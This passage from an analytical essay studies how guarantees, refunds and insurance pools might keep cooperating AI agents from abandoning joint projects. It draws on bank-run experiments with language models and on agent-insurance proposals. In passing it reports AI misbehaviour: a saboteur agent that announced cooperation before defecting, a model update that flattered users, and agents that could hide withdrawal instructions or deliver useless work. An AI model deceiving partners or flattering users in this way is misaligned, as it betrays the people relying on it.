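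The closest thing to a welfare floor in these experiments is a variation in which Anand and colleagues raised the payment after a default from 0 to as much as 0.75, and lowered the payment in good times to keep the average the same. At a θ of 0.8, a stayer then received 1.81 in good times and 0.75 after a default, instead of 2 and 0. The point at which the programs switched from leaving to staying fell by about 0.20, to below 0.77. The updating rule again explains why, because it would now take twelve defaults in a row, instead of five, to bring a score of 1.6 below 1.

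This floor works like fairly priced insurance, since the stayers pay for it out of their own returns. It protects them against the fund's bad luck but not against other investors leaving, which shrinks the 0.75 along with the rest of the stayers' claim. Anand and colleagues expect it only to delay the drift towards leaving, because a payment below 1 still counts as a loss. Even so, the result suggests that a floor could influence agents that learn by trial and error by making bad experiences less bad, an effect the standard theory leaves out. The language model was not given this floor.

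The language model ignored default risk entirely. In its written reasoning, it compared average payoffs and correctly worked out how many other investors would have to leave before leaving became the better choice. At a θ of 0.65, for example, that number is 24. The copies differed in their forecasts of what the others would do. At a θ of 0.55, some copies predicted that everyone would settle on the better outcome, and stayed, while others given the same prompt assumed the worst, or gave even odds, and left.

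*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, concludes that language models are less prone to runs than learning programs but harder to predict. The claim that they are less prone to runs looks too general. It rests on one DeepSeek model, and a later DeepSeek model was the only one of seven that never ran on Fu and colleagues' bank. The models in the two experiments also faced different questions. Anand and colleagues' investors were given the payoff formula and the goal of maximising their return, and they decided only once.

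### Insurance or memory

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates the crisis of March 2023, in which Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors demanded more than $40 billion in a single day. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini played 50 depositors at each of three banks: Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. The depositors could read posts from others in their network. Insured depositors withdrew at a rate of 34.5 per cent and uninsured ones at 81.3 per cent, a difference we would expect if models respond to a guarantee.

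The figures are hard to interpret. They come from a single run, and Rajan and Ruaño do not say what they are percentages of. In the same run, withdrawals came to 30 per cent at Silicon Valley Bank, 40 per cent at First Republic and 6 per cent at the regional bank. If depositors withdrew at either 81.3 or 34.5 per cent, no bank's average could be as low as 30 or 6 per cent. The simulator processed withdrawals of at most a tenth of a bank's deposits per round and closed Silicon Valley Bank once it had lost a quarter of its deposits, so the 81.3 and 34.5 per cent figures may count attempts to withdraw.

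Insured and uninsured depositors were also concentrated at different banks. At Silicon Valley Bank 93 per cent of depositors were uninsured, compared with 40 per cent at the regional bank, which stayed healthy throughout. With 50 depositors at each bank, roughly three in five of the insured were at the regional bank and fewer than one in ten were at Silicon Valley Bank. If the figures pool all three banks, part of the gap between insured and uninsured depositors comes from comparing a sound bank with a failing one.

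In the prompt for the single-bank version, Rajan and Ruaño told uninsured depositors that they would probably lose most or all of their deposits if the bank failed, though by the paper's own calculation a complete run on Silicon Valley Bank would have returned about 93 cents on the dollar. The prompt also listed reasons to withdraw, including worried neighbours and heavy withdrawals in the previous round. A model that follows such instructions will withdraw when uninsured, whether or not it takes the value of insurance into account.

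GPT-4.1 mini may also be repeating what it learned about the crisis in training. It came out two years after the crisis, and its training text very probably included accounts of uninsured depositors fleeing Silicon Valley Bank. The order in which the simulated banks failed is not evidence against this, because Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the stress at the first two, and the banks failed in the same order when they replaced the language model with a simple formula.

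The bank in Fu and colleagues' experiment has almost exactly the proportions that Rajan and Ruaño give for Silicon Valley Bank, with cash equal to 7.5 per cent of deposits and the same early-sale price and final return on its assets. The prompt names no real bank and does not mention deposit insurance. Most models still ran, so they do not need the name to produce a run, though they may recognise the type of situation. When Anand and colleagues removed the fund from their prompt and called the choices Action A and Action B, fewer copies chose the equivalent of leaving, although the payoffs had not changed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, likewise concluded from experiments on herding that AI agents carry over some human conditioning and bias.

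Anand and colleagues argue that the model was not just repeating a known answer, because thirty identical copies would not then have given different forecasts. That is a fair point about the version in which every copy received the true value of θ. But when each copy received its own noisy estimate instead, all of them adopted a threshold rule and some identified the problem as a global game, so they may have recognised the textbook exercise.

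A cleaner test would keep the bank and the wording fixed and change only the amount a depositor recovers after failure, say from 0.80 to 0.90 to 1. The model would be responding to the guarantee if withdrawals fell as that amount rose, and to the word "insured" if they fell only when that word appeared, even where the insurance paid nothing. A guarantor of AI agents would need to know which, since a response to the word alone might not carry over to another model or prompt.

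### Outside banking

Outside bank-run experiments, some models make the opposite mistake and stay too long. In the collective-risk game described earlier, Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players who never contributed. A single player can contribute at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so the group could never reach the target, but the model had to learn this from the others' behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 7.7 units on average before the target was out of reach and almost nothing afterwards. Qwen3-235B contributed 17.8 units before that point and 12.1 after it, and Grok 4.20 contributed 19.6 and 11.1. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the later contributions. A guarantee against desertion would have compensated Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 for contributions that could no longer help reach the target.

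In the same experiments, a single Qwen3-235B player could make a group of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players fail because the Gemini players had contributed exactly their share. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contribute slightly more than necessary and could absorb the shortfall. This slack replaced the missing contribution, which compensating the other players could not have done.

Principals who choose agents by their earnings could make exits more common. Within a single group, the player that pays least always earns most, unless disaster is certain to follow failure and wipes out everyone. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents in one group copying whichever model earns more. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, the resulting groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random. In populations of thirty, where agents met different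 partners, the same process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which pays exactly its share.

*CoopEval* resembles a run less closely, because the payoffs in its games are fixed, whereas each withdrawal from a bank changes what the next depositor faces. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, it uses a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players submit claims and the lower claim earns a bonus. Mediation worked well among capable models, as Fu and colleagues note, and so did contracts. A contract that makes a deserter pay the agent it deserted would both compensate that agent and punish the deserter, so good results from such contracts do not show that compensation by a third party would work.

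No published experiment appears to have paid a guarantee to cooperating AI agents while an adversary attacked them. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studies apologies and compensation between language-model agents, not a third party's promise to cover losses. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) includes attackers and finds that mediation, which is also not a guarantee, held up best against them.

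Fu and colleagues' bank could be adapted to test such a guarantee. Suppose a guarantor promised that every depositor who stays will get back at least 1 for each unit deposited. If withdrawals went just past the bank's limit of 8.48 units and it failed, the guarantor would owe about 1.1 units in total. If the promise prevented the run, the guarantor would owe nothing. The attackers could be depositors that always withdraw. With equal deposits, the bank can survive eight attackers if the other seven depositors stay, but nine would make it fail whatever the others do.

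## A guaranteed floor for those who stay

A guarantor may never have to pay out if everybody believes the guarantee. Diamond and Dybvig proved this for the sound bank described earlier. Insured depositors have no reason to join a run, so no run happens and nobody makes a claim. By the same reasoning, a guarantor could keep a group of AI agents together at no cost, as long as the guarantor can pay, the agents believe it will, and the project is worth continuing.

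### How insurance stops a run

In the model, the government promises full payment to everyone who withdraws and raises the money through a tax. It sets the tax after seeing how many people have withdrawn, and it can tax people who already have their money. The bank cannot do this, because it pays depositors in order of arrival.

Diamond's bank has 100 depositors and expects 25 of them to withdraw early, at 1.28 each. If 60 withdraw early and there is no insurance, the bank liquidates 76.8 of its 100 units, and each of the 40 who waited gets 1.16. With insurance, the tax leaves each early leaver with 1, and the government puts the surplus back into the bank. The bank then gives up only 60 units, the other 40 double in value, and each depositor who waited gets 2.

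Depositors who wait end up with more than those who withdraw, however many withdraw. This stops the run, because a depositor who can wait does not need to guess what the others will do. Only the 25 who need cash withdraw, and the government never collects the tax.

The guarantee costs nothing only if normal withdrawals are predictable. If the number of depositors who really need cash varies, the government may have to collect some tax even without a run. The promise must also be credible, and Diamond and Dybvig think governments have an advantage here because they can tax, whereas a private insurer has to hold reserves. Most guarantors of AI agents would also have to hold reserves, since a cloud provider or a trade association cannot tax firms that have recalled their agents.

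A guarantee is worth much less if the guarantor can break it. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Contract Enforcement* (2005) reports experiments in which sellers could offer buyers a satisfaction guarantee. Sellers who offered one behaved more honestly even when they were free not to honour it, but the guarantee built trust and improved efficiency only when a third party enforced it.

Unlike real banks, the bank in the model also holds riskless assets. Mercatus Center's *Deposit Insurance Is Not Free* objects that government deposit insurance has cost money in practice, and more over time. These costs don't refute the theorem, but they show how much it depends on the assumption that the bank is sound.

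### How large the floor must be

Suppose a guarantor promises to pay each agent in the invoice-database project *g* if the agent stays and the project fails. An agent that stays still gains 3 if the project succeeds, but now loses 6 − *g* if the project fails. If the agent thinks success has probability *s*, its expected gain from staying is 3*s* − (6 − *g*)(1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* exceeds (6 − *g*)/(9 − *g*).

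| Payment *g* | Stayer's loss if the project fails | Chance of success needed | Reliability needed from each of the other nine | Value of staying under a uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 67% | 77% | −3.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 71% | −1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 68% | −0.5 |
| 4.71 | 1.29 | 30% | 63% | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | 61% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | Any above 0 | Any above 0 | 0.9 |

Halving the loss lowers the reliability an agent needs from its partners only from 77 to 71 per cent, but that may be enough to keep it from leaving. If each partner has a 70 per cent chance of staying, an agent without a guarantee should leave, but a guaranteed payment of about 3.4 makes it worth staying.

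An agent with the uniform belief described earlier needs a payment of about 4.71 to stay, or almost four fifths of the loss. Under the assumptions that lead to a single threshold, everyone stays once the payment is above that. If all the agents know the payoffs exactly, a payment below 6 leaves two equilibria, because an agent that stays alone still loses something. At exactly 6 that agent breaks even, and slightly above 6 every agent does better by staying, whatever the others do. The payment should not go above 9, because an agent would then gain more from failure than from success.

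Doubt about the guarantor has the same effect as a smaller payment. If an agent thinks a promise of 6 has a 70 per cent chance of being kept, it should value that promise at 4.2, which is too little to make it stay under a uniform belief. To stay, it would have to be about 79 per cent confident of payment.

The guarantor pays nothing if all ten agents stay, or if the floor is so low that all ten leave and nobody is left to claim. A lack of payouts is therefore no evidence that a guarantee works. The guarantor pays most when the project narrowly fails with seven stayers, who would claim 6 each, or 42 in total. A private guarantor might have to set aside 42 to protect a project whose joint gain is 30.

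The guarantor could limit cover to seven of the agents, at slightly more than 6 each. Those seven would stay whatever the others did. If each of the remaining three knew this, it would stay without cover, because its own contribution would bring the total to eight. The largest possible payout would be the same as with all ten covered, since a failed project never has more than seven stayers, but the guarantor would have fewer firms to check.

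### Insurance that nobody buys

The guarantee so far has been free to the agents. Avramopoulos found that when participants in a stag hunt can buy insurance instead, they may all cooperate without anyone buying it.

In the two-player example, each player gains 10 if both adopt a new technology, loses 1 by adopting alone, and gets 0 by refusing. An insurer offers to reimburse slightly more than the cost of adopting if the other player refuses. Anyone who buys the policy must adopt. If we assume a premium of 0.1 and a reimbursement of 1.2, a player's payoffs are:

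| Player's choice | Other player adopts | Other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt without insurance | 10 | −1 |
| Adopt with insurance | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The proof removes bad options in two rounds. First, adopting with insurance beats refusing whether or not the other player adopts, so no rational player refuses. Second, once each player realises that the other will adopt, adopting without insurance is better because it saves the premium. Both players therefore adopt without insurance. The argument works for any number of players, as long as the reimbursement covers both the premium and the cost of adopting.

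The second round requires each player to trust the other's reasoning. With these numbers, a player should buy the policy if they think there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that the other will refuse. The insurer also has to commit a budget even if it never spends it, which Avramopoulos considers a practical drawback. The analysis leaves to experiments the question of whether real participants would go without cover. In *On incremental deployability* (2018), Avramopoulos similarly claims that the option of making a commitment can be enough to bring about cooperation, even if nobody uses it.

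Some AI agents learn a game by playing it many times rather than by reasoning through it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, trained such agents on a stag hunt in which two hunters got 2 each, an agent that foraged got 1, and a lone hunter got −2, −6 or −10. The researchers let each agent give part of its reward to the other. A gift always leaves the giver with less, so agents that have finished learning give nothing. But early in training, gifts made hunting less risky, and agents that could give them learned to hunt together more often.

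These gifts resemble a guarantee in that they disappear once cooperation is established. However, an agent gives up reward for each gift during training, and nobody promises the gifts in advance. The result supports the idea that temporary protection can help learning agents reach the better outcome, but it does not show that a language model would respond to a promise.

### What refunds leave unsolved

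In the original database project, an agent that leaves gets nothing from the others' success. Many other joint projects benefit even those who contributed nothing, so people may hold back out of greed as well as fear.

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tried to separate fear from greed in small-group experiments. One version removed the fear of loss by returning contributions if too few people gave. Another removed the gain from holding back by making non-contributors pay if the project succeeded. Enforced contribution worked better than the money-back guarantee, and the pattern held in three replications.

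Dawes and colleagues suggested that a money-back guarantee can undermine itself, because someone who expects it to persuade the others to contribute has a reason to keep their own money. Enforcement does not have this weakness, because a person who expects it to work gains nothing by holding back. A guarantee could undermine itself in the same way in the variant of the database project where an agent that leaves keeps a useful copy. In that variant, an agent that expects the guarantee to keep eight others in the project does better to leave.

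The Dawes experiments leave open whether refunds increase contributions. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that contributions in those experiments were somewhat higher with the guarantee, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Cooperation Databank, a collection of results from cooperation experiments, records an effect size of 0.22 for one comparison among 119 people, with a standard error of about 0.21, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. In *Provision of step-level public goods*, Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) later had twelve groups of five play three games each and found that a promised refund increased contributions.

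Refunds matter most when a project needs a lot from its members. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) gave each member of a ten-student group 10 tokens per round and let them contribute any amount. When the group needed 75 of its 100 tokens, groups without a refund succeeded in 6 of 75 rounds, and groups with one succeeded in 24 of 100. When the group needed only 25 tokens, the refund made little difference. The database project needs eight of its ten agents, so it resembles the 75-token case.

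When success paid each student only 10 tokens, a group without a refund contributed an average of 15 tokens a round, while two groups with a refund averaged 72 and 67. The refund persuaded people to contribute, but those two groups reached the required 75 tokens in only two and three of their 25 rounds, respectively. They usually fell just short, probably out of greed, with each student trying to give a little less than their share. AI agents that can vary how much work they put in might do the same.

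A refund had a smaller effect outside the laboratory. List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a university research centre that wanted to buy computers. Half of the letters promised to return donations if the appeal missed its target. The promise raised total giving by 21 per cent but not the number of donors, which was 91 with the promise and 92 without it. Even without a refund, donors had less to lose if the appeal failed than a firm in the database project would, because the centre promised to put their money towards its other expenses.

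Money already in hand had a much larger effect. Donations rose from $581 to $3,260 when people read in the letter that the centre had 67 per cent of the price instead of 10 per cent. A sponsor of AI agents might therefore achieve more by contributing to the project than by insuring it, although the sponsor always spends a contribution but pays out on a guarantee only if the project fails.

### Adding a bonus

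With a plain refund, a person who expects nobody else to contribute neither gains nor loses by pledging. A floor of exactly 6 creates the same tie in the database project, and because of this tie, everyone leaving remains an equilibrium. In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed breaking the tie with a dominant assurance contract, under which people who pledge money get it back with a bonus if the campaign misses its target. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) describes it as a Kickstarter campaign with refund bonuses.

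In the simplest case, everyone values the project equally and the project needs every contribution. Someone who pledges gets the project if all the others pledge too, and it is worth more to them than their share of the cost. If anyone else holds back, the person who pledged gets a bonus. Pledging is better either way, so everybody pledges and the organiser never pays a bonus. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, compare this to deposit insurance.

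In an experiment on bonuses, groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars. Each student valued a project at between 20 and 100, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Without a bonus, 43.5 per cent of campaigns succeeded. A bonus of 20 per cent on all pledges raised this to 60.5 per cent, and a bonus on pledges made in the first minute raised it to 67.0 per cent, although the difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant. In failed campaigns without a bonus, 22 per cent of students gave nothing, compared with 8 per cent under either bonus.

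The bonus worked, but at least a third of the campaigns still failed, and the organiser had to pay the bonus when they did. Based on the average pledges in failed campaigns, the bonus on all pledges cost about 21 dollars per campaign started and the early bonus about 13, or roughly 7 and 4 per cent of a project's cost. Cason and colleagues found that the extra successes could cover such costs. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker result than a guarantee that never has to be paid out.

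Some failures occurred because students who could earn a bonus at any time often waited until the last seconds, when it was too late to make up a shortfall. A guarantor of AI agents could avoid this by covering only agents that deliver their share by an early deadline.

Bonuses may also help agents judge whether a project is sound. An organiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus, so offering one costs it less than it would cost an organiser with a weak project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* (2025) that offering a bonus therefore signals quality. In their experiment, investors put more money into projects when the entrepreneur had chosen to offer the bonus than when the experimenters had imposed it (Marginal Revolution, *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses*, 2024). The signal is imperfect because some entrepreneurs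 with poor projects offer bonuses too, and it would disappear if an outside guarantor covered every project on the same terms.

### Floors that also pay those who leave

A welfare floor sounds like something every agent should receive, including those that leave. In the database project, this can cancel the effect of the guarantee or reverse it. The following designs all use a figure of 2:

| Design | Staying: success / failure | Leaving: success / failure | Chance of success needed to stay |
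|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 3 / −6 | 0 / 0 | 67% |
| 2 to stayers if the project fails | 3 / −4 | 0 / 0 | 57% |
| 2 to everyone if the project fails | 3 / −4 | 0 / 2 | 67% |
| 2 to stayers if it fails, and 2 to leavers in any case | 3 / −4 | 2 / 2 | 86% |
| Payoffs topped up to a minimum of 2 for everyone | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | Any above 0 |

A payment to everyone after a failure doesn't change the incentive to stay, because stayers and leavers gain equally from it. Paying leavers whether or not the project fails makes leaving more attractive, so agents need more confidence to stay than they did without a guarantee. Goldstein and Pauzner similarly find that banks with more generous terms for early withdrawal suffer runs in conditions where less generous banks would not. If all ten agents leave under such a guarantee, the guarantor owes 20 for a project that produced nothing.

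A true minimum payoff lifts a deserted stayer from −6 to 2, so staying never pays less than leaving. But it shrinks the advantage of staying in a successful project from 3 to 1, so a small cost that the example leaves out, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, could lead a firm to leave. The minimum is also expensive. If the project fails with seven stayers, the guarantor owes them a total of 56 and the three leavers a total of 6.

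Paying only those who stay is cheaper and gives the clearest incentive. But an agent that leaves forfeits its cover, even if it leaves because it found the records were corrupt. The contract could let an agent report the problem and keep its claim while somebody investigates.

### What the guarantor would provide, and to whom

The loss of 6 in the database project stands for several things. Money can cover a firm's computing bill. A cloud provider could return the credits an agent used, or restore the place in the queue that a team gave up to join the project. Returned computing time helps only if it arrives while the team still needs it, so credits promised for next month may be worth little to a team with a deadline this week.

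Preventing the loss from disclosed records is better than compensating for it. Firms could submit encrypted records that nobody can read until eight firms have delivered theirs. This copies the assurance contract, which collects pledges only once a campaign has reached its target. Suppose disclosure accounts for 4 of the 6 units of loss and computing for the other 2. With the records locked, a stayer risks only 2 units, and the payment needed under a uniform belief falls from about 4.71 to 0.71. The most the guarantor could owe falls from 33 to 5.

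The guarantor also has to establish who stayed. Avramopoulos assumes that a third party can measure what each participant invested and check afterwards whether it cooperated. For internet routing, Avramopoulos suggests that network operators could monitor one another and slow the traffic of those that break their commitments. The guarantor could not rely on an AI agent's announcement that it is staying, because the saboteur in El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt announced cooperation every time before defecting. An agent can also stay connected while submitting useless records, so the guarantor should check a sample of what each agent delivers.

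Delivery records can also make cooperative agents look like deserters. This happened to some agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment when the simulator reversed their choices. A guarantor that paid only for contributions that arrived would refuse to cover those agents when they needed it. An agent's own log would not be enough proof, because any deserter could claim that its work had been lost on the way. Signed receipts at each step could show where a contribution went missing.

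## Insurance pools and losses that arrive together

Guaranteeing a single invoice-database project can tie up more money than the project earns. An insurance pool lowers that cost by spreading it over many projects, as long as they do not all fail at once. The ten agents in one group cannot insure one another this way, because when their project fails, every agent that stayed loses at the same time and only those that left avoid a loss.

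### How a pool pays

Suppose 100 such groups join a pool and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any period, despite the guarantee, because of attackers or contributions lost on the way, for example. The pool pays up to 42 for each failure, or 6 to each of seven stayers.

Expected claims are 84 per period. Each group therefore pays a premium of 0.84, or about 0.08 per agent, plus a margin for running costs and higher-than-expected claims. The pool keeps the money in a reserve. When a project fails, the stayers file claims. The pool checks that fewer than eight agents delivered their share and that each claimant delivered its own, then pays each claimant 6. To refill the reserve after one failure, the pool needs an extra 0.42 from each group.

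If the groups fail independently, a reserve of 252 covers six failures, which is enough in 99.6 per cent of periods. When it falls short, usually seven groups have failed, and each stayer gets 5.14 instead of 6. If all the groups fail together, the pool owes 4,200 and the same reserve pays each stayer 0.36.

Expected claims are the same in both cases, so a premium based on them does not show how large the reserve must be. That depends on how many groups fail together:

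| Groups that fail together | Expected claims per period | Reserve that suffices in at least 99% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 252 |
| 5 | 84 | 420 |
| 25 | 84 | 1,050 |
| 100 | 84 | 4,200 |

A pool that saves 84 per period would need 50 periods to reach 4,200, and the common failure has a 64 per cent chance of coming first. Refilling the reserve afterwards would take 42 from each group. Since a successful project earns a group only 30, most members would probably abandon the pool.

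A target such as "enough in 99 per cent of periods" can hide this danger. Suppose half of each group's risk comes from its own troubles and half from a cause all the groups share. A reserve of 252 is still enough in about 99 per cent of periods, but in the other 1 per cent it covers only 6 per cent of the claims. A record of 50 periods without a common failure would not be very reassuring either, because such a pool has a 60 per cent chance of achieving it.

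### Why groups may fail together

Groups of agents from unrelated firms may run on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 per cent of the market for the general-purpose models that agents run on. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents. A change to one model can reach all its users at once. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. An update that made agents slightly quicker to abandon a struggling project could affect every group that used the model.

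*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this kind of risk with hurricanes, which start outside the insured businesses and do damage in proportion to their measurable physical intensity. Firms also have little reason to avoid the risk on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared decision rule can look best to each user even though its correlated failures make society worse off. A pool could counter this by charging less to groups that use uncommon models.

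Using different developers' models may not be enough to prevent losses from arriving together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. But these correlations exaggerate the models' shared flaws. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events would surprise both. Similarly, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple baseline predicts, even if they have no influence on one another.

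Matching wrong answers are better evidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for each pair. The paper concludes that a provider's name is a weak guide to whether two models will fail independently.

A pool that covers exits is at risk if its agents leave in the same circumstances. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the bank always failed with four of the seven models. A pool of groups that used one of those models might have faced failures in nearly every group, although real groups would differ more than repeated episodes of one experiment. An insurer could test for this risk by giving agents from different groups the same bad news and counting how many leave.

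Some features of the industry reduce the danger. Trout and colleagues point out that developers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, that most companies building applications keep a backup from another provider, and that developers fix flaws quickly. So far, researchers have shown malicious instructions spreading from agent to agent only in demonstrations. A backup protects a group against an outage, which everyone notices, but is less useful when a model still works and has become too ready to leave.

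### A run on the pool

An underfunded pool can cause agents to leave groups that have no problems of their own. Suppose the pool has 252 and divides it equally among all valid claims. If eight groups fail in the same period, their 56 stayers get 4.50 each. An agent with the uniform belief described earlier needs a guaranteed payment of about 4.71 to stay. If agents in the other 92 groups expect payments to fall to 4.50, they should leave too.

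This differs from a bank run because an agent that leaves its project gives up its claim on the pool, while a depositor who leaves takes money out of the bank. If every agent in the other 92 groups left at once, the pool would have no further claims to pay, but those groups would lose a joint gain of 2,760.

The rules of the pool can make a run more likely. If it paid claims in order of arrival, six groups would be paid in full and the seventh would get nothing, so agents would have to guess their group's place in the queue. If members could withdraw their contributions at any time, the pool could also face an ordinary bank run. Treating all claims equally and making premiums non-refundable would remove these two problems, but the pool would still be short of money.

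### Two designs that insure users

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules for people who delegate tasks to AI agents. For work such as preparing slides, a third party holds the user's fee in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. Escrow is not enough when an agent must control the user's money before anyone can judge the result, so the user can also buy cover from an underwriter, who prices the risk and promises to pay for defined losses.

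In one example, a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee goes into escrow, the user pays the underwriter a $0.20 premium, and the agent deposits $1 as collateral. The agent then makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt as evidence. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the underwriter repays the loss up to a limit, and the agent may forfeit its collateral. If the agent refuses to provide collateral, the user can still go ahead without cover.

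Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure probability of 15 per cent. When premiums equalled expected claims, users insured 45 per cent of jobs and their losses were 61 per cent lower than without the scheme, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. A 10 per cent margin on premiums left it with a surplus of 3,419. With a 100 per cent margin, users insured only 13 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent.

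The 61 per cent figure leaves out the premiums that users paid, so their net benefit was smaller. The deficit came from one simulation and could be bad luck, because the underwriter in that part knew each job's true risk and would break even on average by charging exactly the expected claims. It still shows why an insurer needs a margin or some capital, since without either an ordinary run of bad luck makes it insolvent.

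Low losses for users can be a sign of a badly run insurer. When the simulated underwriter failed to recognise any risk, it charged nothing for cover. Users chose cover for 82 per cent of jobs, and the underwriter ended 67,483 in deficit. Hua and colleagues warn that an underwriter who underestimates risk becomes insolvent and its guarantee loses credibility. That loss of credibility could start a run on a pool. The simulation drew each failure independently, so it does not test what happens when many agents fail together.

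*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that specialised insurer agents vouch for the agents that do the work. The insurer deposits a stake, which it loses if the insured agent misbehaves and the user wins a claim. In return, the agent pays premiums and lets the insurer inspect its private logs, which can stay inside secure hardware to keep them from becoming public. Several insurers can share the task. One might test whether the agent resists malicious instructions, another might check its spending limits, and a third could rely on both checks when it provides the final stake.

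A user who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can add a larger bond, which the insurer must match, and an outside verifier decides. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Hu and Chen prove that an equilibrium exists in which the agent behaves honestly and the insurer pays every valid claim. The proof requires that the agent would lose more than it gains by misbehaving, the insurer's stake covers the user's loss, and the verifier never makes a mistake. They report no experiments.

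The condition on the insurer's stake covers one agent and one loss. An insurer that held a full stake for each of 100 agents could pay every claim, but it would tie up as much money as if each agent had provided its own. To tie up less, it would have to back several agents with the same stake, which could run out if they failed together. Hu and Chen list correlated failures from shared models as an open problem.

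Both designs insure users against an agent's failure, but they don't insure cooperating agents against the exit of others. A policy that did so would have to name the agents that stay, or their principals, as the insured parties, and pay them when there were fewer contributors than the project needs. The insurer would also need the delivery records and the exception for justified exits described earlier.

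Collateral would be harder to adapt, because no single agent causes an exit spiral. If three agents left the database project, each would have to forfeit 14 to cover the stayers' loss of 42. Few firms would risk 14 for a gain of 3. Smaller deposits could still discourage agents from leaving out of greed, but somebody else would have to pay most of the compensation.

### Who buys cover

A pool that charges everyone the same premium may lose its most reliable members. Suppose half of the 100 groups have a 1 per cent chance of failing and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. The common premium is 0.84, but the reliable groups have expected claims of only 0.42 each. If they leave, the premium for the rest must rise to 1.26. This is adverse selection, in which insurance attracts the riskiest buyers because buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. In Hua and colleagues'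 simulation, higher premiums also drove away lower-risk users.

AI agents make the problem worse because important differences between them are hard to see from outside. Trout and colleagues describe two customer-service agents that give financial advice and look similar, but only one has reliable filters and human oversight. An agent's risk can also change during the policy if its developer updates the model or its owner changes the instructions. In a pool that covers exits, an agent may have a hidden standing instruction to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. The insurer would have to read that instruction or test the agent's behaviour, since a questionnaire might not reveal it.

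An agent that plans to leave has no reason to buy insurance that pays only agents that stay. A purchase therefore suggests that the buyer plans to stay, but it may also be a sign that its partners are unreliable, since the buyer may distrust them. A cloud provider could avoid this selection effect by requiring every group it hosts to join the pool. The reliable groups would then subsidise the others, unless the pool could identify the reliable groups and charge them less.

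### What commercial insurers cover

Existing business insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from a Washington think tank, says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites press reports that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose cover over a mere accusation. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, is also worried about broad exclusions.

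A filing does not always lead to an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. Many policies were written before AI agents existed and neither include nor exclude them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, so insurers are carrying risk they have not priced.

Some insurers offer AI cover, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Kevin Kalinich, a broker at Aon, told the *Financial Times* that insurers are reluctant because they can absorb one large loss, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently control this risk by keeping limits low and excluding large outages at model developers. Such an exclusion would leave a pool of cooperating agents without cover just when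 many groups needed it.

The German insurer Munich Re sells a policy that pays when an AI system's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. A pool insuring the database project could similarly pay when fewer than eight agents deliver valid records. Both parties could check that number without arguing about why each agent left.

### A government behind the insurers

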